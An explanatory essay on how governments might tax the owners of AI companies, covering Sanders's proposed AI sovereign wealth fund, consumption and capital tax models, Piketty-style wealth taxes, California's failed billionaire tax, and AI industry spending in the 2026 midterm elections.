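Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to have both the income and the voting rights from shares in AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported the text of his bill on 18 June. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), the bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The companies would pay in shares instead of cash. Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would hold nearly $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per American.

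A payment of $1,000 a year is not enough to live on. If the companies grew, Sanders would spend the gains on public goods such as education, housing and healthcare. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, including rich families but also pension funds and ordinary savers, who own a large part of the industry. If a company with 100 shares issued another 100 to the fund, each old share would entitle its owner to half as much of the profits as before.

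The bill would also give the fund voting shares and equal representation on company boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Without such rules, owning half of a company's ordinary shares might give the public no control. Anthropic's founders, for example, would still hold their special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

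The president would nominate the seven commissioners who cast the fund's votes, and the Senate would confirm them, so a president whose party controlled the Senate could fill the commission with allies. Those allies would have enormous influence at every large American AI developer at once, which no founder or banker has today. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, also objects that the government would have a reason to make sure these companies never failed. That concern is reasonable, because a government that needed the dividends might protect the companies from new competitors or overlook dangerous products. The fund could avoid much of the concentration of power by holding shares without votes, but the founders would then keep control.

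Sanders says the public couldn't lose money even if AI shares crashed. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but schools or housing programmes that depended on the fund would lose income.

Some AI companies have made milder proposals. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed policies including a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested taxes on robots and that Sam Altman called the document a starting point. Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income. President Trump has called a government stake in AI companies an interesting idea. They agree with Sanders that the public should share in the gains, but not on how much. AP reports that Sanders and Altman remained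 far apart on this when they met. Sanders's bill has not become law.

### Taxing wages, then spending, then AI

A government that pays a basic income needs something to tax, and wages would raise less as their share of income fell. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s/(1 + εs)

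Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when their take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, but under 10% when they receive 10%. All American taxes now raise about 25% of GDP. If the labour share fell below about 29%, wage taxes alone could not raise that much at any tax rate.

Korinek and Lockwood would then tax what people buy. Suppose a family has $150 million and the government adds a 50% tax to the price of everything. The fortune now buys $100 million worth of goods, so the family loses a third of its purchasing power. It can't avoid the tax by investing the money first, because it will pay the same rate whenever it spends the proceeds. For the same reason, the tax gives it no reason to save less.

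Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax a household's subscription to a chatbot, but not the chips and robots that companies use to produce things. They write in *The future of tax policy* that taxing computing power now would be like taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which would benefit from this advice, but the company had no input into the analysis.) They also favour taxes on profits that don't depend on new investment, such as profits from land or a monopoly.

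In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without wages, a government could make everyone's consumption almost equal by setting an extremely high tax on spending and sharing out the revenue. Real governments couldn't go so far, because people would buy on the black market or make more things at home. Replacing all current American taxes with a tax on spending would already require a rate of about 37.5%. If that tax reached its practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on ordinary returns to capital, although it would discourage some investment.

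A tax on spending would also stop working if most output never reached consumers. This could happen if a few owners already had everything they wanted, or if AI systems controlled the capital and reinvested nearly all they produced. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital directly. They compare choosing the rate to deciding how much of a growing tree to harvest.

Suppose AI systems have $100 trillion of capital, which grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax at the end of the year raises $4.8 trillion and leaves $115.2 trillion. A 15% tax raises $18 trillion but leaves only $102 trillion. Eleven years later, the 4% tax would be raising more each year than the 15% tax. The best rate depends on how much people prefer to consume now instead of later. It is about 4% in the simplest version of the model, but about 11% if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get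 richer.

### The case for taxing large fortunes every year

A tax on spending would do little to limit the power of a billionaire who reinvested everything, because he could buy more companies each year and pay hardly any tax. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would be more efficient than a tax on capital. But they calculate that ownership would still become completely concentrated in the long run. Rich people might also put off spending in the hope that a later government would cut the rate. Trammell and Patel therefore support Piketty's proposal for a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes.

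Such a tax could be fairly low if the richest grew only slightly faster than everyone else. Suppose their wealth grows by 12% a year and all wealth grows by 10%. Their share of the total then grows by a factor of 1.12/1.10 each year, or about 1.8%, and doubles in about 39 years. To hold the share steady, the government has to remove the difference at the end of each year. The required rate is

t = 1 − (1 + g)/(1 + f)

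where f is the growth rate of the richest owners' wealth and g is the growth rate of all wealth. In this case t is 1.8%. The calculation assumes that the people who receive the revenue save it, so that total wealth still grows by 10%. In each row of the table, the richest owners' wealth grows a fifth faster than the total.

| Growth of all wealth | Growth of the richest owners' wealth | Time for their share to double | Tax that holds it steady |
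|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 73 years | 0.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 39 years | 1.8% |
| 30% | 36% | 15 years | 4.4% |

A one-time tax would have a much smaller effect. In the case shown in the middle row, if the government took 5% of the richest owners' wealth, they would regain their old share in less than three years.

Even a yearly tax might leave founders in control. The special share that gives Anthropic's founders most of the general votes pays no dividend, so it has little value as an investment. A 1.8% tax on that value would cost them almost nothing. Reducing their control would require changes to company law.

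Trammell and Patel argue that as long as democracy survives, full automation should make redistribution easier. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

### Moving away, valuing companies and investing less

Rich people can avoid a local tax by leaving. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. According to a Stanford study cited by CBS News, billionaires who had already left, including Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had moved about $540 billion out of the tax's reach, or 30% of the wealth of California's billionaires. The study concluded that the tax might raise only about $30 billion, rather than the $100 billion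 its supporters expected.

Departures explain only part of that gap, since 5% of the remaining $1.26 trillion would still be $63 billion. Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, two Nobel-winning economists who supported the tax, point out that California has attracted more venture funding since the tax was proposed. A national tax would be harder to escape by moving, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

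Trammell and Patel worry more that owners would respond to a tax by building in other countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. He leaves his existing machines where they are and invests all his profits in the other country. He would have twice as much capital there after about eight years if his return is 5% a year, or after about a year and a half if it is 30%. Owners could also build robot factories almost anywhere, because the factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce.

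Large countries can pressure tax havens today. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But if capital could produce growth without workers, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need strong international cooperation, which would become harder to achieve. A tax on land avoids this problem because land can't be moved, but it can't raise more than landowners earn from their land.

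Governments also have to decide what a fortune is worth, which is easy for shares that trade every day but much harder for shares in private companies. Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so a 5% tax on a 1% stake would have been about $190 million in February and $750 million in November. Owners of private shares might also struggle to find the cash to pay the tax. Ynet's *The ‘Avengers’ won* gives the example of Patrick Collison, much of whose fortune is in shares of Stripe, the private payments company he runs.

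Owners could pay the tax in shares, as Sanders proposes for AI companies. An owner who hands over 5% of their shares has paid 5% whatever the company is worth, and doesn't have to find a buyer. The government would still need a valuation to decide who was rich enough to owe the tax, and it would become a shareholder in many private companies.

Lower investment may be the most important cost after full automation. Growth in rich countries now depends mainly on better technology, so lower saving does not permanently reduce the growth rate. But if machines built more machines without human help, every dollar owners spent instead of investing would slow growth.

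Whether a tax on the richest leaves everyone else wealthier depends on how much it slows growth. Suppose the richest start with 20% of all wealth. After 39 years without a tax, total wealth is 41 times as large, the richest own 40% of it, and everyone else owns about 24.5 times the original total. If a tax holds the richest at 20% but cuts growth from 10% to 9% a year, everyone else owns 23 times the original total. They are slightly poorer than they would be without the tax, but they own 80% of all wealth instead of 60%. If the tax cuts growth only to 9.5%, they own nearly 28 times the original total, so both their wealth and their share are larger than without the tax.

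The best evidence on how people respond to a yearly wealth tax comes from Switzerland, where rates differ between regions. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2022), Brülhart and colleagues found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. People moving house accounted for about a quarter of the increase, and higher house prices for a fifth. Extra saving explained little of the rest, so much of it was probably wealth that people had been hiding. Swiss banks didn't report customers' savings to the tax authorities, and less wealth would probably be hidden in a country that required banks to do so. The study can't measure what would happen to investment in an economy without workers.

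Trammell and Patel consider large inheritances a particularly good target for taxes. Around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances probably discourages less saving than taxing people while they are alive. The government could use the revenue to give every child a starting sum.

### How California voted

Proposition 40 lost by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Opponents spent $378 million, while the supporting campaign raised $33.5 million. Brin alone gave the opposition $102 million. If he had not moved to Nevada before the cut-off date, the 5% tax on his $260 billion fortune would have been $13 billion, more than a hundred times his donation. Ynet reports that the billionaires kept themselves out of the opposition's advertising, which featured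 emergency workers and local organisations.

The tax failed because of political opposition as well as money. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state's largest teachers' union both opposed it. In June the health workers' union behind the measure offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered it flawed, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

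Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. The legislature can't repeal it, so supporters of a wealth tax would have to win another statewide vote. The health workers' union had already said it planned to try again in 2028.

Taxes on high incomes did better with voters. Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted a rate of 8.4% above the same level. Californians extended a higher tax rate on personal incomes above $371,000. But founders can avoid most of these taxes for years by keeping their shares, because gains on shares usually don't count as income until the owner sells.

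### AI money in the midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on November's congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A rival group, Public First Action, wants stricter rules and had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic.

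Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of the 48 races were still undecided when the article was published. Many of the group's candidates were in safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence of its influence. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

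The groups' best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million in his favour. Bores lost even though his supporters spent more. But the attack also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

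Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than either AI group. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies.

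The largest donors in these reports mostly made their fortunes in technology or venture capital, not banking, and the AI developers among them disagreed about regulation, so these results don't suggest that a united financial elite controls elections. Donors may be better able to block new laws than to decide who sits in Congress, because most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A tax on AI's owners could avoid that obstacle, since the Senate can pass many tax changes by a simple majority under a special budget procedure. The president could still veto the tax.
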